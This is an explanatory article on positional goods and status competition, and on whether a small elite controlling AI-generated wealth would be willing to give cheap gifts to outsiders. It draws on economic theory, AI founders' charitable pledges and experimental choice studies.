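# Status competition and positional goods as limits on elite generosity

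## What makes a good positional, and how another person's gain can be a cost

Status competition is rivalry over relative standing rather than over things people need or enjoy for their own sake. Economists have used it mainly to explain spending, such as why families build larger houses than they need for comfort. Its central concept is the positional good, a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. The concept is also relevant to giving, because a gift changes the recipient's relative standing.

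Suppose a small group decides what happens to nearly all of a society's wealth, as might happen if a few people controlled very advanced AI. These people are the controllers, and the outsiders are everyone whose share depends on what the controllers choose to give. If the controllers had enough wealth, a negligible share of it would make every outsider well off, so even slight goodwill seems enough to secure the gift (the cheap-gift argument). This argument includes what the giver loses but leaves out how the giver feels about the recipient's gain. Someone who dislikes that gain in itself may refuse a gift that costs almost nothing. The question is whether people at the top of a society dislike such gains enough to refuse.

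### Hirsch, Veblen and Frank

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). His positional economy covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in an absolute or socially imposed sense, or that become crowded as more people use them. His son Donald Hirsch, in *Note Biografiche*, contrasts it with the material economy, where rising productivity can expand supply indefinitely. Fred Hirsch (1976) argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a part of the book, that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for social distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

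If only one house in a town has a sea view, its owner can lose in two ways. Newcomers might build in front of it and block the view, which an owner with no interest in status would mind just as much. Or the town might fell a row of trees so that every house can see the water, in which case the owner would keep the same view and lose only the distinction of being the one who has it. Hirsch's definition covers both losses. Vatiero, in *The Institutional Microeconomics of Positional Goods*, sets aside goods like suburban land, which are positional only because their total amount is fixed, and concentrates on pride of superiority, status and power. A town with more stone and land could build more towers, but still only one could be the tallest.

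The strictest definition comes from the Italian economist Ugo Pagano, and Vatiero sets it out for two people. With a private good, their amounts add up to the total available. With a public good, such as clean air, each enjoys the whole. With a purely positional good, their amounts add up to zero, because one person's superiority is the other's inferiority. Few things are purely positional, and wealth is not, since it also buys food and medicine. Schneider (2007), in *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods*, observes that Pagano, Robert Frank and R. C. O. Matthews each redefined the term to support his own argument. Schneider reads Hirsch as meaning goods that raise status because only a minority can enjoy them.

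Hirsch's most relevant forerunner here is the American economist Thorstein Veblen. In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Veblen argued that ownership is rooted in emulation, and that people accumulate wealth to compare well with others. In his account, a person below the normal standard of his class is chronically dissatisfied, and once he reaches it, he strains to put an "ever-widening pecuniary interval" between himself and the average. Veblen concluded that no general increase in a community's wealth, however evenly shared, can satisfy this desire. He relied on broad observation of societies rather than measurement, so his claim about the widening interval is best taken as a hypothesis.

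Frank, an economist at Cornell University, treated positionality as a matter of degree. In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), he describes a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people, he reports, say they would take the smaller house. But most choose four weeks of holiday while others get six over two weeks while others get one. Housing is therefore strongly positional and holiday time much less so, although both absolute amount and relative standing matter in each case.

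Frank derives from this a kind of externality, a cost that one person's action imposes on someone who had no say in it. In *Should public policy respond to positional externalities?*, Frank (2008) says a positional externality occurs when new purchases change the context in which people judge a positional good they already own. If some job candidates start wearing expensive tailored suits, the other candidates' suits compare less well, even though those suits haven't changed.

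In most of Frank's examples, the cost falls on people who earn less. Top earners build bigger houses, those just below them revise their idea of an acceptable house, and so on down the income scale. The median new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. According to Frank, that is more than twice the increase predicted by theories that leave out positional concerns. *Cardinal Sins?*, a theoretical paper on status spending, also describes the rich as imposing costs on those below them, and compares this to a factory polluting a river. *Assume the Positional*, a published reply to Frank, accepts that positional scarcity exists but argues that various mechanisms reduce the waste and that Frank overstates the case for government action.

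Status can limit generosity only if the effect also runs in the other direction, with gains by people below making people above less satisfied. The literature on positional spending makes such an effect conceivable, but it mostly measures something else.

### Four things a status-minded person may care about

"Status" covers at least four different concerns, and a gift affects each of them differently.

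Ordinal rank is a person's place in an order, such as first or second, regardless of how far ahead of the next person they are. *Positional goods and legal orderings* (Pagano and Vatiero, 2018) illustrates it with a story from Plutarch, in which Julius Caesar passes a small barbarian village and says he would rather be first there than second in Rome.

The gap is a person's distance from those lower down, measured as either a difference or a ratio. Veblen's accumulator cares about this gap, so being first would not satisfy him if the others were close behind.

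Exclusivity is the value of having something because others want it and cannot have it. Other people's wealth affects this value only if it lets them get the thing too. Veblen describes societies in which a taboo reserved certain foods and drinks for the superior class. Price can also exclude people. The families of medieval San Gimignano, in Tuscany, built some eighty towers for display and left a gap about the width of a brick between neighbouring towers. Vatiero's explanation is that shared walls would have made towers cheaper and let less wealthy families build them.

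Deference is other people's service, obedience and visible respect. In Veblen's account, a great man keeps lesser gentlemen as courtiers and retainers, and their idle consumption displays his rank. Pagano and Vatiero find the same pairing in law, where one person's claim is another person's duty and nobody can hold a power unless someone else is subject to it. Deference can survive gifts and may even depend on them, since the patron feeds his retainers. A gift threatens deference when it leaves the recipient with no further need of a patron.

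An example shows how far these concerns can diverge. Ada has 1,000,000, Ben has 990,000 and Carl has 100. A sea voyage costs 1,000, and Carl works as Ada's servant because he has no other income. Ada gives Carl 900, which is 0.09 percent of her wealth.

| What Ada may care about | Before the gift | After the gift |
|---|---|---|
| Rank order | Ada, Ben, Carl | Ada, Ben, Carl |
| Difference between Ada and Carl | 999,900 | 998,100 |
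| Ratio of Ada's wealth to Carl's | 10,000 to 1 | 999 to 1 |
| Who can afford the voyage | Ada and Ben | All three |
| Carl's service | Carl needs the job | Carl can leave it for a time |

If Ada cares about rank, she has lost only the 900. If she cares about the difference, her lead has shrunk by less than a fifth of one percent. If she cares about the ratio, it has fallen by nine-tenths, and if she prized the voyage because people like Carl could not take it, she has lost that pleasure entirely. The ratio is an awkward measure for the cheap-gift argument, because a given sum narrows it more when the recipient is poorer. Anyone who predicts that the rich will refuse because they care about status has to specify which of these they care about.

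### The gap to outsiders and peer rank

Ada kept first place because Ben was 10,000 behind her. If Ben had 999,500 instead, the same gift would leave Ada in second place with 999,100. She may not mind Carl's gain, which still leaves him far below her, but she objects to falling behind Ben.

Status can stop a gift in two ways. The giver may care about the gap between herself and outsiders, and so dislike the recipient's rise, or she may care about peer rank, her place among others at the top, and so dislike her own fall. Either concern leads Ada to refuse, but a change in who pays affects the two concerns differently.

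If Ben makes the gift, Ada's place among her peers is safer than before, so she would welcome it if she cared about peer rank. She would not welcome it if she cared about the gap between herself and Carl, since Carl gains the same amount whoever pays. If Ada and Ben both give 900, Ada stays ahead of Ben, by 999,100 to 998,600, but Carl ends up with 1,900 and Ada's ratio to him drops to about 526 to 1. A rule that made all the rich give together would therefore resolve the worry about peer rank but make the worry about the gap worse.

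Frank's comparison with an arms race applies to competition for rank among peers. Two rival nations both spend more on weapons, and neither becomes safer. Both would have been better off holding back, but a nation that held back alone would be exposed. Frank therefore looks to taxes, which bind all competitors at once. Such taxes would not help with a controller who wants outsiders to stay poor, because for that person the collective gift is the worst outcome.

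Exclusivity and deference mostly depend on the gap between the elite and outsiders, because the recipient's rise destroys them. The division is not always clean, since a rich collector may want a painting precisely because other rich collectors cannot have it.

### Looking up and looking down

Most of the evidence that people care about relative standing concerns how they compare themselves with those who are better off, so it does not show that the rich resent the progress of the poor.

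Frank's housing question, for example, offers a choice between a 4,000-square-foot house that is smaller than everyone else's and a 3,000-square-foot house that is larger. A person who hated being below others but didn't care about being above them would still choose the 3,000-square-foot house. The question doesn't test whether people living in 3,000 square feet would object to their neighbours moving from 500 to 2,000. Neumark and Postlewaite, whom Frank cites, also measured a response to someone ahead. They compared married women with their sisters and found that a woman was 16 to 25 percent more likely to look for a paid job if her sister's husband earned more than her own.

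Frank also cites research in which people report less happiness where average neighbourhood income is higher. This finding is less clearly about comparison with richer people, since the average can rise when poorer neighbours catch up as well as when richer ones pull ahead. It also concerns people who live close together.

Frank argues that falling behind local rivals could be fatal in early human societies, while comparisons with people distant in time or space are "typically irrelevant". If he is right, the controllers should care mainly about their status relative to each other, and peer rank would be a more serious obstacle to giving than the gap to outsiders. However, the evolutionary part of his argument is conjecture. The studies he cites also do not single out people at the very top, for whom the relevant audience might be society at large, as Veblen's ever-widening interval would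 predict.

One of Frank's observations does concern people who compare themselves with those below them. Within firms, pay varies less than workers' productivity does. He argues that the most productive workers accept less than they contribute in return for having colleagues below them, while those colleagues receive a premium for putting up with low rank. Firms may well have other reasons for compressing pay. If Frank is right, though, people will give up money to rank above others, and that money goes to the people below them. This fits a desire to be above others much better than a desire to be far above them, and it is compatible with considerable generosity as long as the ranking doesn't change.

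In an intermediate case, a person resists the rise of someone just behind them for fear of being overtaken. An outsider with a ten-thousandth of a controller's wealth could become many times richer without posing that threat.

### Other motives for the same refusal

A controller might refuse to make a cheap gift out of greed rather than concern for status, wanting every last unit for the comfort or security it could buy. Veblen emphasizes emulation, but he also lists comfort, security from want and power as reasons for accumulating wealth. But greed concerns only the giver's own loss, so it is a weak reason for withholding 0.09 percent of a fortune, and it gives Ada no reason to object if Ben pays.

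Relative wealth sometimes matters as a means to something else. Frank points out that a median household that fails to keep up with local spending on housing ends up sending its children to below-average schools. *Are Positional Externalities Different?* argues more generally that many positional externalities cause "large and tangible economic costs" as well as bad feelings. A controller could have a similar complaint if enriched outsiders bid up the price of coastline. That would be an ordinary material cost, and a small one for as long as the controller could outbid them thousands of times over.

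A cruel person wants others to be badly off, whereas a person who cares about the gap wants them to be further behind and may be content for them to live comfortably. If everyone's wealth were multiplied by ten, Carl would be much better off but every ratio would stay the same, so someone who enjoyed Carl's poverty would object, while someone who cared about ratios would not.

Fear of rivals is the hardest motive to separate from status. A nation that consumes less than its rival may feel some discomfort, as Frank says, but a nation with fewer weapons may lose its independence. Vatiero gives the example of an enemy alien in wartime, who suffers when the country around him spends more on defence. Controllers might likewise refuse to enrich outsiders because they expected outsiders to use the money to organise against them. If so, they would probably be readier to give things that are hard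 to turn into power, such as medical care, than money or land. But power is itself a positional good, as Pagano and Vatiero argue, and people with means of their own are harder to command. A controller who wants to go on being obeyed may be protecting both his safety and his standing, and may not know which he has in mind.

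## The claim that a sliver of AI wealth would make everyone rich, and the reply from status

In January 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that a small share of AI wealth would be enough to make everyone rich. People in Silicon Valley had been saying that they had only a few years to "escape the permanent underclass", because once AI did all paid work, anyone without a fortune would have no way to make one. Alexander's reply, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, described two vast regions of possible futures, one where everyone dies and one where everyone has plenty, with a "tiny shoreline" between them where a few oligarchs own everything. He told his readers that they would be fine even in that future. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has promised a tenth of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander concluded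 that the worst they could expect there was to own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

### From growth to gifts

Many readers objected to the moon in Alexander's argument, and he restated his case without it in *Open Thread 415*. He supposes that if AI makes human labour obsolete, the economy might grow 100-fold, as it did through the Industrial Revolution, or a million-fold if industry spread across the solar system. People with some savings would then not need a gift, since 100-fold growth would turn $25,000 in the stock market into $2.5 million.

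When an economy is 100 times larger, 1 percent of it equals the whole of today's economy, so a transfer of 1 percent keeps outsiders without savings about as well off as they are now. After million-fold growth, 0.0001 percent is enough. Alexander's figures are the shares needed to maintain current living standards, and making people rich takes a larger share. The table extends his arithmetic and assumes that outsiders are nearly everyone and live entirely on the transfer.

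| What outsiders receive | Share needed after 100-fold growth | Share needed after million-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today's standard of living | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Ten times today's | 10% | 0.001% |
| A thousand times today's | More than the whole economy | 0.1% |

If growth were on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, a gift that made everyone ten times richer would take a tenth of all wealth, which is too large a share to call a sliver. The strong form of the claim holds only if growth is closer to the million-fold case.

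The remaining premise is that the rich will be willing to part with the necessary share. Alexander expects this because Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government, and because many people getting rich from AI have said they want to give. The 25 percent is poor evidence for a world where controllers decide alone, because taxpayers today do not choose whether to pay. The 2 percent is voluntary, but it includes gifts to donors' own churches and universities. It easily exceeds the lowest threshold in the table but only narrowly exceeds the 1 percent threshold.

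A year earlier, Alexander had considered the same future with more attention to rank in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Rudolf Laine's essay on capital after AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can). As Alexander summarises it, Laine argues that AI will do all work, including founding companies, and that everyone will have equally good investment advice, so existing fortunes will grow at the same rate and keep their proportions for ever. States will also have less reason to treat citizens well, because a strong economy will no longer need educated and fairly free workers. Laine's best case is a richer, more unequal Norway where everybody lives well but nobody can rise. He doubts that a comfortable life there is much to look forward to, though he does not deny that a cheap gift might provide one.

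Alexander gave eight reasons why this future might not arrive, several of which involve status. Benevolent AIs might equalize wealth slowly, letting the rich enjoy their relative position for a generation or two so that they don't feel robbed. Voters might lose patience with "immortal unemployed plutocrats lording it over them forever" and tax them. Relics from before the AI era, or land on Earth, might become prestige goods, a form of inequality he considers fairly harmless.

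He also imagines each plutocrat as the god-king of a colony world, competing with the others for subjects by offering better material conditions. Here the desire for deference makes rulers generous because they need subjects, but only while those subjects can leave, and the god-kings might prevent that by owning the ships. In another of his scenarios, the plutocrats all move to a gated world, and the average person never meets anyone of a different wealth level. If Frank is right that people compare themselves mainly with those nearby, this separation would make the rich care less about the gap between themselves and outsiders and more about their rank among peers.

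### Whose pride the gift might hurt

Alexander concedes in *Open Thread 415* that permanent inequality might still hurt. Even if everyone were richer than today, having a neighbour whose moon was 20 percent bigger for ever "might grate for some people". But his example concerns the owner of the smaller moon, who has no say in whether a gift happens. It does not cover an owner of the larger moon who minds the neighbour's moon growing.

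Alexander takes consolation in there being many kinds of status. He names the singer Dolly Parton and the education campaigner Malala Yousafzai alongside Jeff Bezos. In the moon essay he recalls St Veronica, who is said to have handed Jesus a cloth on his way to the crucifixion. Churches still honour her, while everyone has forgotten the richest olive merchant in Jerusalem that year. Alexander is urging well-off readers to do something more memorable than make money, but the same reasoning applies to controllers, so the desire for status could also motivate the cheap gift. A controller who wanted to be admired for millions of years might do better by giving moons away than by keeping them.

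### The other slight urges

The most direct reply to Alexander is that powerful people have other slight urges besides goodwill. A controller with great wealth could indulge a faint wish to dominate people at the same negligible cost as a faint wish to help them. Until now the powerful have needed the powerless as workers and soldiers, and AI would end that need. Critics who reason this way expect some outsiders to live comfortably under kind controllers and many others to live under people who enjoy having power over them. They predict that, on balance, extreme inequality of power will produce more harm than charity.

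The critics are right that if slight motives become decisive when they cost nothing to satisfy, this must apply to all slight motives. Anyone who applies the rule only to goodwill needs to explain why. But critics simply assert that the wish to dominate is common and would usually outweigh goodwill. Some cite rulers whom power made cruel, such as Robespierre. Such examples show that some people have the motive, but not how many controllers would share it. Robespierre also governed during a war and had real enemies, so it is hard to separate his cruelty from his fear of rivals.

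Wanting to dominate people is also different from wanting to keep them poor. Like Veblen's patron, a controller who wants deference can keep his dependants in comfort, but he would rather pay them an allowance he could stop than give them a moon outright. A small gift would also leave a very large gap between controllers and outsiders. Suppose 1,000 controllers share everything equally and pass 0.0001 percent of it to 8 billion outsiders. Each controller would still have about eight trillion times as much as each outsider, which is enough for a controller who only wants a very large lead. A controller might still refuse to give if he resents any narrowing at all, or if he measures his position by the ratio and the outsiders began with nothing.

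### What the giving of billionaires can and cannot show

Sceptics often point to how little the very rich give now. Forbes calculated in 2023 that the 400 richest Americans had given away less than 6 percent of their combined net worth over their lives. People do not seem to become much less selfish as they become thousands of times richer, and many billionaires postpone their largest gifts until death, when they can no longer use the money themselves. Sceptics add that AI companies could already commit all their profits to the public but mostly choose not to.

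These are good reasons to think that billionaires are selfish, but the cheap-gift argument allows for selfish controllers. Even 6 percent is several times the share that Alexander needs after 100-fold growth, and 60,000 times the share he needs after million-fold growth. The argument is weaker on where the money goes, because a fortune can finance a concert hall, a university or a laboratory without making the average outsider any richer. By the sceptics' account, most Americans give nothing to relieve poverty abroad.

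Optimists object that present giving is a poor guide to how people would give if they were vastly richer. Evidence about how generosity changes with income covers one or two orders of magnitude, or several more if it includes billionaires, whereas the wealth of whole galaxies might be some 40 orders of magnitude beyond an ordinary income. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to both sides, because nobody has observed either goodwill or pride at that scale.

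Some optimists go further and doubt that selfish people would have anything left to want. They say a Californian has no more use for tens of thousands of stars than for two or three. That is plausible as a claim about use, but it is a much weaker reply to concerns about status. People whose every material wish is satisfied can still lose something, but only in comparison with others. If Ada can do nothing with her ten-thousandth star, she may still want it in order to have more than Ben, who has 9,999.

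The extra stars do, however, have a material use. In the epilogue of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about how the transition to advanced AI might go well, people hold tradable claims to resources in space. The rich buy up other people's galaxies, and the poor remain rich by the standards of 2026. A July 2026 critique of the epilogue objected that more than luxury is at stake. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times the usable energy of one, and that energy would keep a person alive, or a mind running, into the distant future. People care less about having a bigger mansion as their mansion grows, but their desire for more years of life may not fade. The critique proposed forbidding the sale of these claims, or leaving most of space unallocated so that later generations could compete for it. If nobody could sell their claims, outsiders would also not have to rely on a gift.

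Wanting resources for a longer life is a material motive, not a status one, but it could be a stronger reason to refuse to share than ordinary greed. A controller with enough energy to live a trillion years would lose a million of them by giving away 0.0001 percent of it. If every year is worth as much to her as the last, slight goodwill may not persuade her to give up that much time.

### Forethought on people who never have enough

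In *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), the research organisation Forethought studied people with this kind of endless appetite. The paper is about goods that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Each person would like the good to exist but would rather others paid for it.

In Forethought's simplest example, a million people own a galaxy each. Each can spend it on something only the owner values, such as simulated copies of themselves, or on something they all value, such as flourishing new civilisations. Everyone values a unit of the private good a thousand times as much as a unit of the shared good, so each person acting alone buys the private good. If all million switch together, each gives up one galaxy's worth of the private good and gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared good, which they value a thousand times as much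 as what they gave up. Forethought infers that it may not matter much how much people care about consumption, status competitions or personal ideological projects. If enough of them care even slightly about the same moral goal, they could all gain by moving their spending to it together.

The deal works only when the number of people who join exceeds the factor by which each prefers their private good to the shared one. A hundred controllers with the same preferences would refuse it, since each would give up something worth 1,000 units for something worth 100. In a more extreme example from Forethought, people value the private good 5 billion times as much as the shared one. A single decision-maker with $100 trillion spends $400 on basic needs, where further spending soon adds little satisfaction, and the rest on the private good. If ten billion people divide the same wealth and coordinate,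 for instance through taxes, they spend $99 trillion on the shared good.

That single decision-maker is a problem for the cheap-gift argument. He has some goodwill and an enormous fortune but gives nothing, because he always values the next dollar more when he spends it on himself. Slight goodwill therefore leads to giving only if the controller's private wants diminish at some point or he gives by habit. Forethought notes that people today behave somewhat as if they set aside a fixed fraction of their resources for moral causes, however much good a dollar can do. Controllers who kept such a habit would give outsiders plenty if the fraction went to outsiders and exceeded the shares in the table.

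For a small elite without that habit, Forethought's argument depends on correlated choices. The idea, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, starts from the possibility that the universe, or a multiverse, contains huge numbers of agents who reason alike but can never contact each other. Under evidential decision theory, a person judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. If a controller spends a dollar on the shared good, she has evidence that very many similar agents are doing the same. She values that good wherever it exists, so her dollar seems to buy an immense amount of it. If she keeps the dollar, the others probably keep theirs, and she gains nothing from their private spending.

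On this reasoning, even a world dictator might give up his private projects. But the agents must exist, share his moral goal, and make choices that are correlated with his. Forethought thinks a correlation of 1 percent could be enough when the numbers are so large. The dictator must also accept this way of making decisions. If he counts only what his own dollar causes, he will expect giving it away to do only a dollar's worth of good, and he will keep it.

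The model assumes that everyone is indifferent to other people's private goods. Controllers who compete for rank among their peers are not, and this makes the case for a deal stronger than in the model. If they all cut their spending on display by the same proportion, they keep their ranks and free up money, as in Frank's arms race. But wanting to stay above outsiders weakens the case for a deal that helps them. All controllers can enjoy that position without taking anything from one another, so it is a kind of shared good, and controllers who each cared about it slightly might coordinate to protect it. Forethought allows that people could converge on bad goals and gives sadism as an example. Even a good shared goal may not help outsiders, since controllers could turn from status contests to building happy civilisations in empty galaxies and leave the people on Earth as they were.

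### What the founders of AI companies have promised

Alexander's moon example is based on a real pledge. Members of Giving What We Can, a group founded in Oxford in 2009, promise to give away at least a tenth of their earnings for life. Amodei joined as a student in 2010 and was its 43rd member, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), and his fellow Anthropic founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark have also signed. The pledge covers income, but Alexander describes it as a tenth of Amodei's wealth.

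A larger promise followed within weeks of the moon essay. Fortune (2026) reported in January that all seven Anthropic founders would give away 80 percent of their wealth. NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* reports that Amodei announced the pledge in an essay warning of concentrated wealth. He said many rich people in technology believe philanthropy is bound to be fraudulent or useless, and he called that belief "cynical and nihilistic".

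Anthropic's founders promised to give away 80 percent of their stock, which was worth $112 billion when the company sold shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026. In its prospectus, the company calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, which do not legally bind the founders. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, adds that the founders have not yet settled the timing, amounts and recipients, and cannot freely sell or give away most of their shares for up to a year.

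Separately, Anthropic as a company has put 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches the shares that employees pledge to charity. It has already transferred the fund's shares, but it owns the fund outright and has announced no timetable for payments. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* points out that a company of this kind, unlike a charitable foundation, has no duty to pay out a minimum each year. Anthropic says the fund might pay money directly to groups whose jobs AI has affected, which would be closer to the gift in Alexander's argument than a research grant would.

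The promises at rival companies are older or looser. Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have joined the Giving Pledge, whose members say they will give away at least half their wealth. Observer's *Meet the 14 Billionaire Families and Individuals Who Joined the Giving Pledge* (2025) cites an Institute for Policy Studies finding that the combined wealth of the original American members has grown by 283 percent in 15 years. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times their stake and promised the rest to a nonprofit. If AI wealth had become astronomical, almost all of OpenAI's profit would have gone to that nonprofit. After a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 percent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. That is a very large endowment, but it would give the foundation a much smaller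 share of astronomical profits than the cap would have.

For the cheap-gift argument, these promises are encouraging evidence of intentions but weak evidence of delivery. The Anthropic founders have named a far larger fraction than any in Alexander's arithmetic, but they did so while they still need the goodwill of staff, customers and governments, which controllers would not need. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". The sum so far, $112 billion, would also come to only $14 each if split equally among 8 billion people. That would rise to $1,400 each if the founders' stock rose 100-fold, and $14 million if it rose a million-fold.

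The pledges would lower the founders' rank somewhat among their peers. At the offering price their average holding was about $20 billion, and keeping a fifth of that would leave $4 billion, which would move them well down any list of technology fortunes. Because all seven have promised the same percentage, the pledges would not change how their Anthropic holdings rank against one another. The founders would also lose little control over the company. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) explains that they together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, although a separate trust can appoint most of the board. A founder who gave away 98 percent of their stock would still help decide how to cast those votes.

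## Accepting less so that others have less still: three choice studies

A promise to give is weak evidence of how the giver would feel if outsiders caught up. Economists and psychologists have studied this by asking people to choose between distributions of money, some of which leave the chooser or the chooser's group with less but better off relative to others. The subjects were students, voters and online volunteers, so the results show how common the motive is among ordinary people, but controllers may differ.

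### Two imaginary worlds

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one pair, they would earn either $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000, or $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both worlds, so the higher income would buy twice as much. About half chose the lower income.

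Respondents were most willing to accept less of a good in order to have more than others when the good was physical attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least willing when it was holiday time. Grolleau and Saïd repeated the survey in France and found mostly consistent results in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?* (2008).

*Revisiting Positional Choice* (Behringer, Endres and van Treeck, 2024) reports a larger and more recent version from Germany, which surveyed 1,552 people aged 18 to 75 in December 2022. Respondents chose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000, or said they had no preference. For income, 32.8 percent chose the relative advantage, earning €3,000. The share fell to 25.3 percent for working hours and 16.4 percent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the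 relative advantage than the absolute one, preferring a child who scored 100 when others averaged 90 to one who scored 110 when others averaged 120.

The German share for income is well below the Harvard one, even though the Germans had to give up only a quarter of their income rather than half. Some of the difference is probably because the Germans could answer "no preference", while the Harvard respondents had to choose.

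Behringer and colleagues also checked whether a tendency to compare oneself with others explained the choices. They scored each person from 1 to 7 on three statements, such as "I am not the type of person who compares often with others". Each extra point towards comparing oneself with others was associated with a higher chance of choosing the relative advantage, by 3.7 percentage points for income and 4 percentage points for a child's IQ. So the survey seems to pick up a concern with relative standing, although many people who seldom compare themselves with others also chose the relative advantage.

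It is less clear whether this concern grows with wealth. People who were more satisfied with their income were slightly more likely to choose the relative advantage, by about 2 percentage points for each step on a seven-point scale, once the researchers controlled for the other attitudes they had measured. Perhaps people give more weight to rank once they have met their material needs. But respondents in the highest income bracket were, if anything, less likely to choose the relative advantage than those in the lowest. That bracket began at a household income of €5,000 a month, far below a billionaire's income.

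### Being behind and being caught up with

Researchers often turn these answers into a number. Suppose a person's satisfaction equals her own income minus some fraction of the average income of others. She is indifferent between the two worlds when that fraction equals the difference in her own income divided by the difference in theirs. Mageli (2021) uses this ratio in *Levels and Subjects* to set the amounts in her survey questions. In the Harvard question, the ratio is 50,000 divided by 175,000, or about 0.29. Anyone who chose the lower income acted as if each extra dollar of others' average income reduced her satisfaction at least as much as losing about 29 cents of her own.

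If that held at every level of income, it would be a serious problem for the cheap-gift argument, because controllers would feel a loss whenever outsiders gained. But the formula assumes that the chooser minds another person's extra dollar equally whether that person is richer or poorer than the chooser, and the two-worlds question does not test this.

Like Frank's housing question, the Harvard survey cannot distinguish someone who enjoys being ahead from someone who only dislikes being behind. A respondent might not mind what others earn as long as they earn less than she does, but feel each dollar by which she trails them as a loss of 60 cents. In the second world she trails by $100,000, so her $100,000 income is worth only $40,000 to her. She therefore prefers the first world, where she earns $50,000 and trails nobody, even though she would pay nothing to stop poorer people from catching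 up.

In the version that Mageli describes, the respondent can also choose a third world, where she and everyone else earn $50,000. Her income is the same as in the world where others earn $25,000, but theirs is doubled. This option helps to distinguish people who value the gap, who should reject it, from people who only dislike being behind, who have no reason to. Celse (2012), in *Is the positional bias an artefact?*, repeated Solnick and Hemenway's survey with an added option of this kind, and most of his subjects chose equality. He concluded that many of the earlier "positional" answers had come from people who wanted equality but had not been offered it.

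Celse's result is encouraging for the cheap-gift argument, because most people passed up a lead. But they may have been hiding their envy, which few people like to admit. Mageli tried to avoid this problem in a survey of 1,119 Americans. Half chose for themselves and half for a hypothetical grandchild, for whom they could want a lead without seeming envious. Those choosing for a grandchild were significantly more likely to want the relative advantage in housing, but otherwise it made little difference whom they chose for.

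People who want to be ahead may not want to be far ahead. The University of Vermont, where Solnick taught, summed up one of her later surveys as "just ahead of the Joneses". Controllers with that preference could give away a great deal.

### Vladimir's choice

In an Eastern European fable, God offers a poor peasant called Vladimir anything he wants, on condition that his neighbour Ivan receives twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. Psychologists call a milder version "Vladimir's choice", in which people accept less for their own group so that it does better than another group.

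The idea comes from experiments that the social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues published in 1971. They sorted people into groups on trivial or random grounds and asked them to divide rewards between members of the two groups, using tables of paired amounts now called Tajfel matrices. A person could aim for the largest total, the largest amount for their own group, or the largest difference in their group's favour. Many people leaned towards the largest difference, even when it left their own group with less. Tajfel's explanation, social identity theory, is that people base part of their self-regard on their groups, so they feel better when their group compares well with another.

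Sidanius, Haley and colleagues (2007), in *Vladimir's Choice and the Distribution of Social Resources*, tried this with real social groups. They asked 186 white undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to imagine that the university's governing board was about to fund student organisations, some mostly white and others mostly minority. Of these students, 176 answered, each choosing one of seven ways to divide the money.

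| White organisations | Minority organisations | White lead | Students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $19 million | $25 million | −$6 million | 20 (11.4%) |
| $17 million | $21 million | −$4 million | 12 (6.8%) |
| $15 million | $17 million | −$2 million | 18 (10.2%) |
| $13 million | $13 million | 0 | 98 (55.7%) |
| $11 million | $9 million | $2 million | 12 (6.8%) |
| $9 million | $5 million | $4 million | 8 (4.5%) |
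| $7 million | $1 million | $6 million | 8 (4.5%) |

With each step down the table, white organisations receive $2 million less and minority organisations $4 million less. The first row gives white organisations their largest budget and also has the largest total, but only 11.4 percent of participants chose it. More than half chose equal shares, and 15.8 percent chose one of the three rows that put white organisations ahead.

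The students who chose equal shares gave white organisations $6 million less than the first row would have. Some may have wanted fairness and others may have disliked seeing their group behind, and the task does not separate these motives. But they did not choose to put their group ahead, which would have cost white organisations another $2 million.

The 28 students who chose a lead come closer to showing the motive that would make someone withhold even a cheap gift. Twelve of them took the smallest lead, 11 to 9. The other 16, about 9 percent of the sample, gave up a further $2 million or $4 million of their own group's money to widen the lead. Fear of falling behind can't explain that, because the white organisations were already ahead at 11 to 9. These students seem to have wanted a larger gap, or to have wanted minority organisations to have little.

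### Who makes the choice

Sidanius and colleagues expected the choice to depend partly on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much a person favours some groups ranking above others. Their version had 16 items, including "Superior groups should dominate inferior groups". They also measured perceived competition with two statements, including one that better jobs for African Americans mean fewer good jobs for whites.

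Both measures predicted how far down the table a student went. The correlation was 0.31 for social dominance orientation and 0.23 for perceived competition, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Both still predicted it in a regression that also included gender, economic conservatism and ethnic identification (standardised coefficients of 0.27 and 0.18). How strongly students identified with being white made no significant difference, which is some evidence against social identity theory. Together, the measures explained only about 14 percent of the variation between students.

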